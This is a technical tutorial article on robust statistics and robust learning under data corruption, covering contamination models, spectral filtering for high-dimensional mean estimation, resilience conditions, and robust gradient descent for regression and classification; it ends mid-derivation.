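# Robust learning from corrupted training data: regression, support vector machines and neural networks

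## How does corrupted data mislead a learner, and how can a mean be protected?

Robust learning is the study of how to train a model when part of the training data is wrong and nobody knows which part. The wrong examples may come from a faulty instrument, a careless annotator, or an attacker who planted them, which is called data poisoning. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s and solved most of it long ago for data with a single variable. With hundreds or thousands of variables, their methods either took far too long to run or became less accurate as the number of variables grew. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists found fast ways to estimate the mean of a corrupted set of points with little or no loss of accuracy as variables are added. The gradient used to train most models is itself a mean, so the same methods can also protect regression models and classifiers.

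### What a learner minimises

In supervised learning the learner receives examples (x, y). The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the measurements taken on a patient, and the label y is the quantity or class to predict. The learner chooses the parameters w of a model, and a loss function ℓ(w; x, y) measures how badly the model with those parameters predicts y from x. The aim is a low population risk, meaning a low expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution D that produces the clean data:

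R(w) = E[ℓ(w; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody knows D. The usual substitute is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) over w.

Least-squares regression, logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks all train in roughly this way, but with different models and losses. Substituting the average for the expectation works because an average over many independent draws from D is close to the expectation under D. It stops working when some of the examples did not come from D. Each example has a weight of only 1/n in the average, but many losses are unbounded, so a single example can still change the average by any amount.

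### Who may change what

How much harm corrupted data can do depends on what the person corrupting it, called the adversary, can change. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a 2023 textbook by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, sets aside two mild kinds of error: random noise from a known source and small inaccuracies in every measurement. The harder case, which matters here, is error that affects only a small fraction of the data but can take any form. That fraction is the corruption rate, ε. The examples the adversary supplied are the outliers, whether or not they look unusual, and the unaltered examples are the clean data.

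The oldest model of this kind is Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber. Each example comes from D with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution N with probability ε, so the learner draws from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εN. The adversary can choose any N but must do so before seeing any data, and can only add examples.

Strong contamination gives the adversary more power than Huber contamination does. In the definition of Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the adversary inspects n clean examples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary examples in their place. The corruption can therefore depend on the sample, and deletion alone can do harm. An adversary who removes the patients with the highest blood pressure, for example, biases the average without inserting any unusual values. Bahng and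 Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, their notes on a lecture by Sam Hopkins at MIT, add that the adversary knows which algorithm the learner will run and has unlimited computing power. They consider this a natural model of data poisoning. It also covers cases with no adversary, where the data come from a distribution slightly different from the one the statistician assumed. Up to a small change in ε, a guarantee under strong contamination also holds under Huber contamination.

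In a third model, which applies to labelled data, the adversary may change the labels y of an ε fraction of the examples but cannot change any input x. This labels-only corruption reasonably describes a data set whose inputs come from a trusted source and whose labels come from paid annotators. It is much weaker than strong contamination, as the example below shows.

In all these models, the learner is judged only on clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane contrast this with agnostic learning, an older framework in which the learner must fit all the data as well as it can, errors included. The corruption rate must stay below one half, because an adversary who controls half the sample can make it an equal mix of two distributions, and no algorithm can then tell which one was clean. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that whether the learner knows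 ε makes little difference in most cases, although there are exceptions.

### One bad point in a hundred

The smallest regression problem has one input, one slope and no intercept. The model predicts y by wx, and the loss is the squared residual (y − wx)². Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives the least-squares slope

w = Σxy / Σx².

Suppose the clean data are 99 points with x equal to 1 or −1 and y = x, so a line with slope 1 fits them exactly. An adversary then adds one point at x = 100, y = −100. The sum of xy becomes 99 − 10,000 = −9,901 and the sum of x² becomes 99 + 10,000 = 10,099, so the fitted slope, which is their ratio, is about −0.98. Corrupting 1% of the data has nearly reversed the slope and raised the expected squared error on clean data from 0 to 3.92.

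This happens because w is a weighted average of the individual points' slopes y/x, with weights x². The outlier has a slope of −1 and carries 10,000 of the 10,099 units of weight, or 99%. The minimisation is still technically correct. At the true slope of 1, the outlier has a residual of 200 and a loss of 40,000, which raises the average loss over the hundred points to 400. At −0.98 the average loss is 3.92, about a hundredth as much, so empirical risk minimisation selects the bad line.

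Fitting the line, deleting the points with the highest loss and fitting again does not remove the outlier here. At the fitted slope, each clean point has a residual of 1.98, while the outlier's residual is 100 × (1 − 0.9804), or 1.96. The outlier therefore fits better than every clean point, so a learner who deletes the worst-fitting example deletes a clean one, and the next fit is worse. With m clean points left, each has a residual of 20,000/(m + 10,000), and the outlier's residual is 200m/(m + 10,000), which is smaller whenever m is below 100. After ten deletions the residuals are 1.98 for each clean point and 1.76 for the outlier. The outlier's residual keeps shrinking with each deletion, so a learner who continued would delete every clean point before the outlier.

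The picture changes if the adversary may alter only labels. Suppose the hundredth point sits at x = 1 and receives the label −100. The slope drops to (99 − 100)/100 = −0.01, which is still useless. But the corrupted point now has a residual of 99.99 against 1.01 for the clean points at most, and deleting the worst-fitting example brings the slope straight back to 1. What protected the outlier in the original example was its extreme input, which let it bend the line towards itself and so erase its own residual. (Statisticians call this leverage.)

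When there is only one variable, inspecting the inputs is a decent defence, because anyone would notice an input of 100 in a column of ones and minus ones. Inspection is no longer a decent defence when there are many variables, and the reason is easiest to see if we ignore the labels.

### Why looking for odd points fails in high dimensions

In robust mean estimation, the learner receives n points in d dimensions, an ε fraction of them corrupted, and has to estimate the mean of the clean distribution. This is not hard in one dimension. A single point placed far enough away can move the ordinary average anywhere, but the median is much safer. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ and enough samples, *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), the first of Jerry Li's University of Washington lecture notes, bounds the median's error by about 2.5εσ when ε is small, or 0.025σ at a corruption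 rate of 1%. If we know only that the clean distribution has variance at most σ², the notes recommend a trimmed mean, which drops the top and bottom 2ε fraction of the points and averages the rest. Its error is of order σ√ε.

Clean points drawn from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The squared length of such a point is a sum of 10,000 squared coordinates, each 1 on average, so its length is close to √10,000 = 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Practically all clean points therefore lie in a thin shell of radius 100 around the mean, and none lie near the mean itself.

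An adversary who controls 1% of the points can put all of them at distance 100 from the mean in the same direction. Checking lengths won't catch them, because they are as long as the clean points, but they shift the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1. With a million points in d = 10,000 dimensions, the average of a clean sample would be off by only about √(d/n) = 0.1. The damage grows with dimension, since an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the points can shift the average by ε√d in this way.

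Taking the median of each coordinate separately does not help. If the shared direction is the diagonal, every outlier is the point (1, 1, …, 1), which in any single coordinate is one standard deviation from the centre, an ordinary distance. The outliers move the median of each coordinate by only 0.0127, but the errors across all 10,000 coordinates combine to √10,000 × 0.0127 = 1.27, which is worse than the error of the plain average.

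Some estimators avoid this loss. The Tukey median is the deepest point in the data, where a point's depth is the smallest share of the data on either side of any hyperplane through it. For Gaussian data, its error is of order ε in any dimension if the sample is large enough. But computing it is NP-hard, so an efficient procedure is unlikely to exist. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 had either a running time that grew exponentially with the dimension or an error that grew polynomially with it. He quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the robust techniques then available could not handle even a regression on a 2,000 by 50 matrix.

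A learner does not need to find all the outliers to protect the mean. Suppose the adversary had placed the same 10,000 outliers (1% of a million points) at distance 100 in random directions. They would be impossible to tell from clean points, but their effects would largely cancel, and the mean would move by only about 0.01. Outliers do harm when they shift the mean in the same direction, but they then also change the spread of the data in that direction, which is easy to measure. In the example with a shared direction, the variance along it is 1 for clean data and about 100 after the attack.

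### The variance certificate

The link between a shifted mean and an inflated variance takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that a fraction 1 − ε of the points in hand are clean, with mean a, and a fraction ε are outliers, with mean b. The overall mean is (1 − ε)a + εb, so the outliers have shifted it away from a by a distance

δ = ε‖b − a‖.

A small group can shift the average by δ only if its own mean lies much further off, at a distance of δ/ε. Now project all the points onto the line through a and b. The variance of a set made up of two groups is the average of the variances within the groups plus a term for the gap between them, so with V for the clean variance along this line and V′ for the outliers' variance,

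total variance = (1 − ε)V + εV′ + ε(1 − ε)(δ/ε)² ≥ (1 − ε)δ²/ε.

In the example, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, so the right-hand side is 99. The spread of the clean points adds 0.99, which gives the total of about 100.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, as a certificate that the outliers have not shifted the mean far. If the variance of the data is at most σ² in every direction, the remaining outliers cannot have shifted the mean by more than σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is of order σ√ε and does not depend on the dimension. The condition is easy to check, although it concerns infinitely many directions, because the largest variance in any direction is the top eigenvalue of the d × d covariance matrix, which standard software computes routinely. The "spectral signature" in the title of the University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) is the large eigenvalue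 that a shifted mean produces.

The adversary may also have deleted clean points, and the same inequality bounds the effect when applied to the original clean sample, split into the points that survived and the ε fraction that did not. If the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the deletion cannot have moved the clean mean by more than σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). This tolerance of deletions is called resilience, and much of the later analysis depends on it. Adding the two bounds, the average of the data lies within 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) of the average of the original clean sample. At a corruption rate of 1%, this is about 0.2σ, regardless of the number of variables.

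The certificate works in only one direction. A large eigenvalue is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the mean is off. If half the outliers sat at distance 100 on one side of the mean and half at the same distance on the other, the variance would again be about 100 while the mean stayed where it was. A distribution with bounded variance can also occasionally produce a clean point so extreme that the sample variance is large. Li's notes handle this by showing that, with high probability, at least a 1 − ε fraction of the sample is well behaved once n is of order d log d/ε, and by counting the remaining clean points as outliers.

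### The filter

When the top eigenvalue is too large, the same computation also yields the direction in which the data are too spread out, namely the matching eigenvector. The filter uses that direction to clean the data. Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), and the same group showed a year later, in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), that a bound on the variance of the clean data is all it needs. The version in the University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025) is about as simple as such an algorithm can be:

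1. Give each of the n points the weight 1/n.
2. Compute the weighted mean m and the weighted covariance matrix, and find its top eigenvalue λ and the matching direction v.
3. If λ is no larger than a fixed multiple of σ², stop and return m.
4. Otherwise give each point a score, its squared distance from m along v, that is, τ = (v·(x − m))².
5. Multiply each point's weight by 1 − τ/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score among the points that still have weight, and go back to step 2.

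The point furthest out along v loses all its weight, and the others lose weight in proportion to their scores. A randomised variant deletes each point with probability τ/τ_max instead of reducing its weight.

These steps don't identify which points are outliers, and the filter will certainly delete some clean ones. It is safe because it deletes more outliers than clean points. In the randomised version, the expected number of clean points deleted in a round is the sum of their scores divided by τ_max, and the same formula holds for outliers. So it is enough to show that the outliers' scores make up at least half of the total.

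At the start, when the weights are equal, the average score over all points is the variance along v, which is λ. The clean points contribute at most their average squared distance from m along v. This is the sum of their variance around their own mean, which is at most σ², and the squared distance between their mean and m, which the certificate limits to order ε(λ + σ²). The clean points therefore contribute at most σ² plus a small multiple of λ. Once λ exceeds a few times σ², this is less than λ/2, so the outliers contribute more than half of the average score. The same argument applies to the unequal weights of later rounds. It also explains the threshold in step 3, because below it the clean points might contribute most of the score and the filter could do more harm than good.

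The required threshold depends on the corruption rate ε. For a corruption rate of 1% and clean variance of at most 1, the inequalities in Li's notes allow the filter to stop once the top eigenvalue is at most about 2.4. The estimate is then guaranteed to be within about 0.43 of the clean sample mean in any dimension. These are worst-case constants, and a more careful analysis would improve them. This form of the proof works for corruption rates up to about 13%.

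In the 10,000-dimensional attack, the filter can remove far more outliers than clean points. With a million points, the contaminated mean is at distance 1 from the true mean along v. The clean points have an average score of 1 + 1 = 2, and each of the 10,000 outliers has a score of 99² = 9,801, the highest in the data. One round of the randomised filter deletes every outlier and about 200 of the 990,000 clean points. The variance along v falls back to 1, and the filter stops.

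A cleverer adversary can force the filter to run for many rounds, so the guarantee has to hold across all of them. In the weighted version, each round takes more weight from the outliers than from the clean points. The outliers start with a total weight of only ε, so the clean points lose at most ε over all rounds. Each round also removes at least one point entirely, so the filter finishes within 2εn + 1 rounds.

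The randomised version could remove too many clean points through a run of bad draws. To bound this risk, Diakonikolas and Kane count the clean points missing from the current set plus the outliers still in it. This count starts at no more than 2εn, rises by one when the filter deletes a clean point and falls by one when it deletes an outlier. On average the filter deletes at least as many outliers as clean points, so the expected count does not increase. Since the count also cannot be negative, the probability that it ever reaches 6εn is at most one third. With probability at least two thirds, the final set therefore differs from the clean sample by fewer than 6εn points, and the certificate applies to it with a somewhat larger ε. If points are removed independently of one another, the probability of failure becomes exponentially small in the number of corrupted points. Diakonikolas and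 Kane nevertheless see practical advantages in using one random threshold for all points, and they report that a small constant number of rounds was typically enough on real data with planted outliers.

The filter requires a moderate amount of computation. Each round needs only a rough approximation to the top eigenvector, which takes time of order nd log d. An adversary can force many rounds by spreading the outliers over many perpendicular directions, because the filter inspects one direction at a time. If the learner first discards points at extreme distances, the filter needs at most order d rounds, and the total time is of order nd² up to logarithmic factors.

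### How small the error can get

When only a bound σ² on the variance is known, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than σ√ε, although the median achieves 2.5εσ on Gaussian data. The University of Washington's *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) shows this with two distributions, one with all its mass at 0 and one with a fraction ε of its mass moved to σ/√ε. Both have variance below σ², and their means are σ√ε apart, but they differ only in the fraction of the data that the adversary controls, so the adversary can make one look like the other. The argument holds for any amount of data. More samples reduce the ordinary sampling error, which is of order √(d/n) for the mean, but not the error due to corruption.

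For Gaussian data with known covariance, the error can be brought down to nearly ε. The tails are so thin that no ε fraction of the clean points accounts for more than about ε log(1/ε) of the variance in any direction, so a filter can require the top eigenvalue to be within that margin of 1. The certificate, sharpened to count only the excess over 1, then bounds the error by a multiple of ε√log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, this is about 0.021 at a corruption rate of 1%, compared with 0.1 for √ε. The five steps above do not achieve this bound without modification. According to the University of Washington notes, when the excess variance is small compared with 1, clean points can account for most of the total score, and the removal argument fails. Diakonikolas and Kane fix this by scoring only the ε fraction of points furthest out along v.

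No estimator can guarantee an error below order ε, because two Gaussians whose means differ by ε overlap in all but about 0.4ε of their mass. Diakonikolas and Kane cite a more elaborate filter that removes the remaining factor of √log(1/ε) when the adversary can only add points. For strong contamination, they cite a result that any improvement takes more than polynomial time in the Statistical Query model, which covers a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages.

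## What must the clean data satisfy for a task to be learnable at all?

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner facing an adversary must assume something about the clean data. If a small group of clean points may lie anywhere, no learner can distinguish it from a group of outliers, and the mean depends on whether the group is clean. It is enough to assume that no small group of clean points affects the answer much. This is much weaker than assuming that all clean points lie close together, which would also be enough but is false in high dimensions, as the previous section showed.

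### Resilience of a mean

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) makes this assumption precise. A set of points is (ρ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has its mean within distance ρ of μ. Similarly, a distribution is (ρ, ε)-resilient around μ if its mean conditional on any event of probability at least 1 − ε is within distance ρ of μ.

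Bounded variance implies resilience. The previous section showed that if the variance is at most σ² in every direction, deleting a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). No better bound is possible from the variance alone, because if a fraction ε of the data sits at one point and the rest at another, deleting the smaller group moves the mean by exactly this amount.

Distributions with thinner tails are more resilient, because the deletion that moves the mean most along a given direction removes the points furthest out at one end. Steinhardt and colleagues use this to show that a distribution is (ρ, ε)-resilient around its mean exactly when, in every direction, the furthest ε fraction lies on average no more than ρ(1 − ε)/ε from the mean. The top 1% of a standard Gaussian averages 2.67, so deleting 1% of it can move the mean by at most 0.027. If we know only that the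 variance is at most 1, we can guarantee a shift of no more than 0.10. If we also know that the fourth moment is no larger than a standard Gaussian's, that limit falls to 0.042. In general, a bound on the k-th moment gives ρ of order ε^(1−1/k).

A sample can contain a large resilient set even when it is too small for its moments to be accurate. In d dimensions, a sample needs about d² points for its fourth moments to be close to their true values in every direction. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, for fixed ε, about d^1.5 points are enough for all but an ε fraction of the sample to form a resilient set, and they suspected that about d log d would be enough. The learner can treat the remaining clean points as outliers.

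### Why any large resilient subset will do

Suppose the learner receives n points, of which (1 − ε)n are clean and form a resilient set S. The learner can search the subsets of (1 − ε)n points until it finds a resilient one, S′, and return the mean of S′. The search must succeed because S is itself such a subset.

The subset it finds, S′, may differ from S and may even contain every outlier. But S and S′ each leave out only εn points, so they share at least (1 − 2ε)n. The shared points are what remains of either set after deleting at most a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of it. If both sets are resilient to deletions of that size, both means lie within ρ of the mean of the shared points, and so within 2ρ of each other. If both sets have variance at most σ², the error is at most 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), or about 0.2σ at a corruption rate of 1%. Under strong contamination, the adversary has also deleted part of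 the original clean sample, which adds at most one more shift of the same kind.

In the 10,000-dimensional attack described earlier, the outliers all lie at distance 100 in one direction. A subset of 990,000 points that includes all 10,000 outliers fails the test because deleting them moves the subset's mean by about 1, whereas deleting any 1% of the clean points moves the clean mean by at most about 0.11. Outliers that passed the test could have done little damage, because deleting them would not move the mean far.

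The argument requires ε to be below one half, but resilience is useful even when most of the data are bad. If only a fraction α of the n points is clean, the method of Steinhardt and colleagues collects disjoint resilient sets of at least αn/2 points each until no more can be found. There can be at most 2/α such sets, and at least one shares enough points with the clean data to have a similar mean. With 40% clean data, this gives at most five candidate means. The learner cannot identify which one is close to the clean mean, and the bound on that candidate's error gets worse as α shrinks.

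### Two conditions for a general loss

The overlap argument relies on the triangle inequality, which implies that two means close to a third are close to each other. A regression or classification loss measures how well parameters perform on a distribution. Since parameters and distributions are different kinds of objects, the triangle inequality doesn't apply. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) replaces it with two conditions.

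Write L(P, w) for how badly the parameters w do on a distribution P. In regression this is the excess risk, meaning the expected loss of w on P minus the lowest expected loss that any parameters achieve there. Write w*(P) for the best parameters on P. An η-deletion of P is any distribution obtained by discarding at most a fraction η of P and rescaling the rest. The conditions, with names added here for convenience, are:

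- **Stability:** the best parameters for P stay good after any small deletion. L(C, w*(P)) ≤ ρ₁ for every η-deletion C of P.
- **Transfer:** parameters that are good on some small deletion are good on the whole. If L(C, w) ≤ ρ₁ for some η-deletion C of P, then L(P, w) ≤ ρ₂.

In mean estimation, L is the distance between w and the mean of P. Stability is then ordinary resilience, and transfer follows from the triangle inequality with ρ₂ = 2ρ₁.

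To see why these conditions suffice, take two distributions P and Q that both satisfy them and differ in at most a fraction η of their mass. (This fraction is their total variation distance.) Keep only the mass that P and Q have in common and rescale it to a distribution C. Since the common part makes up at least 1 − η of each, C is an η-deletion of both. By stability of Q, the parameters w*(Q) are good on C:

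L(C, w*(Q)) ≤ ρ₁.

By transfer for P, parameters this good on C are also good on P:

L(P, w*(Q)) ≤ ρ₂.

With unlimited data, a learner has access to the corrupted distribution, which differs from the clean distribution D in at most a fraction ε of its mass. It can find any distribution Q that satisfies both conditions and differs from the corrupted one by at most ε, then return w*(Q). Such a Q exists because D is one. Q and D differ by at most 2ε, so if the conditions hold with η = 2ε, the excess risk on clean data is at most ρ₂, even if Q is not D.

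A sample of n points always has total variation distance 1 from a continuous distribution, even the one that produced it, because a continuous distribution gives any n particular points no mass. Zhu and colleagues offer two ways around this problem. The learner can look for something close to the clean sample rather than to D, as the subset search does, or it can compare distributions more coarsely. To estimate a mean, it compares only the share of mass beyond each threshold in each direction, and these shares differ between a sample and its source by at most order √(d/n).

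Two distributions that are close in this coarser sense may have no common deletion, but the learner's guarantee still holds. Along any direction, one can cut the top ε off the distribution with the larger mean and the bottom ε off the other, and the first mean is then no larger than the second. Resilience ensures that each cut moves a mean by at most ρ, so the original means were at most 2ρ apart. With comparisons suited to regression, Zhu and colleagues need a sample of order d/ε² to match, up to constants, what unlimited data would allow.

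### What the conditions mean for regression

In regression, stability means that the best line for all the clean data remains nearly the best after removing any small group. With one input and no intercept, let z = y − w*x be the residual at the best slope w*. Least squares makes the average of xz zero on the full data. On a deletion C that average need not be zero, and the excess squared error of w* there is

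(E_C[xz])² / E_C[x²].

Stability therefore fails if a few points have both large inputs and large residuals, so that removing them shifts the fit, or if a few points account for most of the spread in x.

The previous section's example of 99 good points and one outlier shows how this test works. Least squares fitted a slope of −0.98 to the corrupted data, and the outlier's residual was smaller than any clean point's. Deleting the outlier raises that slope's excess error on the remaining data from 0 to 3.92, so the corrupted data fail the stability test even though no single residual looks suspicious. The 99 clean points pass because a slope of 1 perfectly fits whichever of them remain.

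Transfer means that a line which fits most of the data cannot be badly wrong about the rest. Transfer fails when all the information about some parameter comes from a small group of data points. Suppose a trial estimates the effect of a drug that only 0.5% of patients received, and an adversary can corrupt 1% of the data. The adversary can replace every treated patient with an untreated one. Any value of the drug's effect then fits the data equally well, so no amount of computation can recover it.

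Zhu and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large even when the data has thin tails and the labels have no noise. In their construction, the input x takes a fixed non-zero value with probability ε and is zero otherwise, and the label y is exactly wx. Stability holds perfectly, since the true slope has zero error after any deletion. But if the adversary moves the non-zero points to the origin, every slope fits the data, and the error can be arbitrarily large because w can be. They call this the deletion of a dimension.

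For regression, the inputs must keep a fixed share of their spread in every direction after any small part of the data is deleted. If at least half of the average of (v·x)² remains for every direction v, the proof by Zhu and colleagues gives transfer with ρ₂ = 8ρ₁. One sufficient condition is hypercontractivity, which bounds the fourth moment in each direction relative to the square of the variance. A known bound on the size of w also limits the damage.

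### What they mean for classification

Classification is easier than regression in one respect, because a classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1. Deleting a fraction η of the data can therefore lower the error rate by at most η, so a classifier with an error rate of at most ρ₁ on the remaining data has an error rate of at most ρ₁ + η on the whole. Transfer thus holds with ρ₂ = ρ₁ + η for every distribution.

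Zhu and colleagues also allow the loss on the deletion to differ from the loss on the whole, and the hinge loss of a support vector machine is a useful choice for the deletion. This loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), with labels y of 1 or −1. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 on every misclassified example. Suppose some linear classifier has average hinge loss at most h on the clean data. The learner finds a nearby distribution Q with the same property and takes the best classifier for Q. On the common part of Q and D, its average hinge loss is at most h/(1 − 2ε), because the same total loss now falls on no less than 1 − 2ε of the mass. Its error rate there is no higher than that. Even if it misclassifies everything in the rest of D, its overall error rate is at most

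(1 − 2ε) · h/(1 − 2ε) + 2ε = h + 2ε.

If a line separates the clean classes with enough margin to make h zero, the bound is 2% at a corruption rate of 1%. It requires no moment condition and does not depend on the dimension.

The guarantee can still be poor when one class is rare. If one transaction in 200 is fraudulent, an adversary with a budget of 1% can remove every fraudulent transaction from the training data. A classifier that approves everything then has an error rate of 0.5%, which is within the bound, but misses all fraud. If L measured the error rate on fraudulent transactions alone, transfer would fail for the same reason as in the drug trial.

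The two conditions are sufficient, but they don't always give the best possible bound. For means, and for any other loss that behaves like a distance, Zhu and colleagues show that choosing the distribution closest to the data is optimal up to a factor of 2. For classification, they construct a case where it is far from optimal. One candidate clean distribution has its class boundary at x = 1, another has it at x = 3, and the data are an equal mixture of the two. At corruption rate ε, a learner that chooses one candidate risks misclassifying a fraction 2ε of the points from the other. A boundary at x = 2 can do much better under both, depending on how the points between 1 and 3 are spread. For example, at a corruption rate of 1%, its error can be 0.2% instead of 2%.

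### From possible to computable

None of these procedures is practical. With 1,000 points and a corruption rate of 1%, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of 990 points to search, and the number grows exponentially with the sample size. Directly testing a single subset for resilience also requires checking all of its large subsets.

Efficient methods instead rely on a property that implies resilience and is easy to check, such as bounded variance, which the filter checks with an eigenvalue computation. Bounded variance is also less restrictive than it looks, because Steinhardt and colleagues prove that resilient sets largely satisfy it. If deleting up to half of a set's points shifts its mean by at most ρ, then at least half of the points form a core whose variance is at most 288ρ² in every direction. The constant is large, but it does not grow with the dimension.

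Checking only the variance can nevertheless reduce accuracy. If the clean data have bounded fourth moments, an error of order ε^(3/4) is possible. At a corruption rate of 1%, that is 0.03 (ignoring constants), compared with 0.1 for √ε. The University of Washington's *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (2025) reports that all known efficient algorithms achieve only an error of order √ε for data with a bounded k-th moment for some constant k ≥ 4 and no further structure. The obstacle is that nobody knows how to certify efficiently that a higher moment is small in every direction. When the clean covariance is known to be the identity, Zhu and colleagues avoid this obstacle and obtain the better rate by checking the variance alone, with a tighter threshold.

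For a general loss, the learner can check the variance of the per-example gradient, the derivative of the loss on one training example with respect to the parameters. Suppose deleting a fraction η of the clean data moves the mean gradient by at most ρ at every parameter setting w, and every permitted w has norm at most R. Any two parameter settings are then at most 2R apart, so the deletion can change the difference between their risks by at most 2Rρ. Zhu and colleagues conclude that stability holds with ρ₁ = 2Rρ and transfer with ρ₂ = 4Rρ. These bounds are not always the best possible, but they reduce both conditions to resilience of the mean gradient, which is guaranteed when the gradients have bounded variance.

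## Why does a robust mean suffice to run gradient descent?

If the per-example gradients have bounded variance, a task can be learned, and quickly. Most learners minimise their training loss by gradient descent, which uses the data only to compute a gradient at each step. That gradient is the mean of the per-example gradients, so a robust mean estimator can protect every step from corrupted data.

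### The gradient as a mean

Gradient descent starts from some parameters w₀ and repeatedly moves them a short way against the gradient of the risk, with a step size η:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇R(w_t).

The population risk is an expected loss, and the derivative of an expectation is the expectation of the derivatives. At any fixed w, therefore,

∇R(w) = E[∇ℓ(w; x, y)].

The learner can compute the gradient ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) for every training example. At most a fraction ε of these vectors come from outliers, so estimating ∇R(w) is robust mean estimation with the same corruption rate. Ordinary training uses the plain average of these vectors, and outliers harm it by distorting that average.

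In the earlier example of 99 clean points and one outlier, the gradient for one example is (wx − y)x, with the squared loss halved for convenience. At w = 0, each clean point has a gradient of −1 and the outlier has a gradient of 10,000. Their average is about 99, which pushes the slope down, away from the correct value of 1. Their median is −1, so one step of size 1 takes the slope from 0 to exactly 1. A step of size 1 using the median also reaches 1 from the least-squares slope of −0.98. The outlier has a smaller residual there than any clean point, but the gradient multiplies the residual by the input, so the outlier's gradient is 196 and each clean point's is −1.98.

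Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, turned this observation into a general method. Classical robust statistics replaces the loss with one that gives outliers less influence, and the new objective is often too hard to minimise. Other statisticians kept the loss but minimised a robust estimate of its mean, which led to similar difficulties. Prasad and colleagues leave the loss alone and change the algorithm:

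1. Fix the number of steps T and divide the data into T batches.
2. At step t, compute the per-example gradients at w_t on batch t.
3. Apply a robust mean estimator to them to get g_t.
4. Move to w_t − ηg_t. If this lies outside the permitted set of parameters, take the nearest point inside.

The reduction does not depend on the model. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) treats it as the standard approach and applies it to models that pass a linear function of the input through a known curve. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026), the learner has many related tasks, and each task's whole gradient is one sample for the robust mean.

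### Two gradient estimators

For Huber contamination, Prasad and colleagues adapt an estimator by Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, the other group behind the 2016 advance. The estimator first discards the gradients that lie far outside the bulk of the data. It then computes the covariance matrix of the remaining gradients and splits the space into the d/2 directions of largest variance (the top principal components) and the other directions. In the low-variance half, it takes the plain average. It projects the gradients onto the high-variance half and repeats the procedure there until one dimension is left, where a trimmed average is enough.

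The variance certificate makes the plain average safe in the low-variance half of the directions. Once the far points are gone, the outliers can add only a limited amount of variance, so they can greatly inflate it in at most half of the directions. In the low-variance half, the variance stays within a constant factor of σ², the largest variance of the clean gradients in any direction, so the outliers can shift the mean there only by order σ√ε. Each of the log₂ d halvings adds one such error, and the errors lie in perpendicular directions, so they combine to order σ√(ε log d). In 10,000 dimensions the extra factor is about 3.6. Prasad and colleagues prove the bound for clean gradients with bounded fourth moments, and the sampling error becomes small once n is well above both d and εd², up to logarithmic factors. Using the filter instead would remove the factor √log d and also cover strong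 contamination. The rest of the algorithm would stay the same, because the analysis uses only the size of the estimator's error.

The second estimator is for heavy-tailed data, where there is no adversary but the distribution itself occasionally produces extreme values. The learner divides the gradients into blocks, averages each block, and returns the geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. An extreme value spoils only the block that contains it. If the learner accepts a probability δ of failure, the method uses 1 + 3.5 log(1/δ) blocks, rounded down, and the error is at most

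11 √(tr(Σ) log(1.4/δ)/n),

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the gradient's variances over all coordinates. For the plain average, a bound on the variance guarantees only √(tr(Σ)/(δn)). At δ = 0.01 the plain average has the better bound, by a factor of about 2.4, but at one in a million the geometric median's bound is about 24 times smaller. Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, add a condition that Prasad and colleagues had left out, namely that each block must hold at least two examples, so a very small δ requires more data. The method offers little protection against an adversary. At δ = 0.01 there are 17 blocks, and nine well-placed outliers are enough to spoil a majority of them.

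The learner also has to choose settings such as ε, and a contaminated validation set makes the usual comparison of average losses unreliable. Prasad and colleagues suggest a tournament between the models that different settings produce. The learner compares two models on the set of examples to which the first gives a higher probability than the second. Each model predicts what share of the data should fall in this set, and the one whose prediction is further from the observed share loses. The learner keeps the model that loses the fewest comparisons. Outliers can change an observed share only by about ε, but they can change an average loss by any amount.

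### Why the errors do not build up

Robust gradients are never exact, because the outliers leave an error that more data cannot remove. Gradient descent tolerates this error if the risk R is curved enough. Suppose the curvature of R lies between a and b in every direction, with a > 0. Then a is the strong convexity constant of R, and b is its smoothness constant. In least squares, the curvature in a direction is the variance of the inputs in that direction, so b/a is the condition number κ.

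The gradient is zero at the best parameters w*. Elsewhere ∇R(w) = H(w − w*), where H is the average matrix of second derivatives between w* and w, with all its eigenvalues between a and b. A step of size η with the exact gradient multiplies the part of w − w* along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue c by 1 − ηc. With η = 2/(a + b), this factor falls from (b − a)/(a + b) at c = a to −(b − a)/(a + b) at c = b. Each step therefore multiplies the distance to w* by at most (b − a)/(a + b).

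Now let D_t be the distance from w_t to w*, and suppose the robust gradient has an error of at most αD_t + β. The step multiplies this error by η, so

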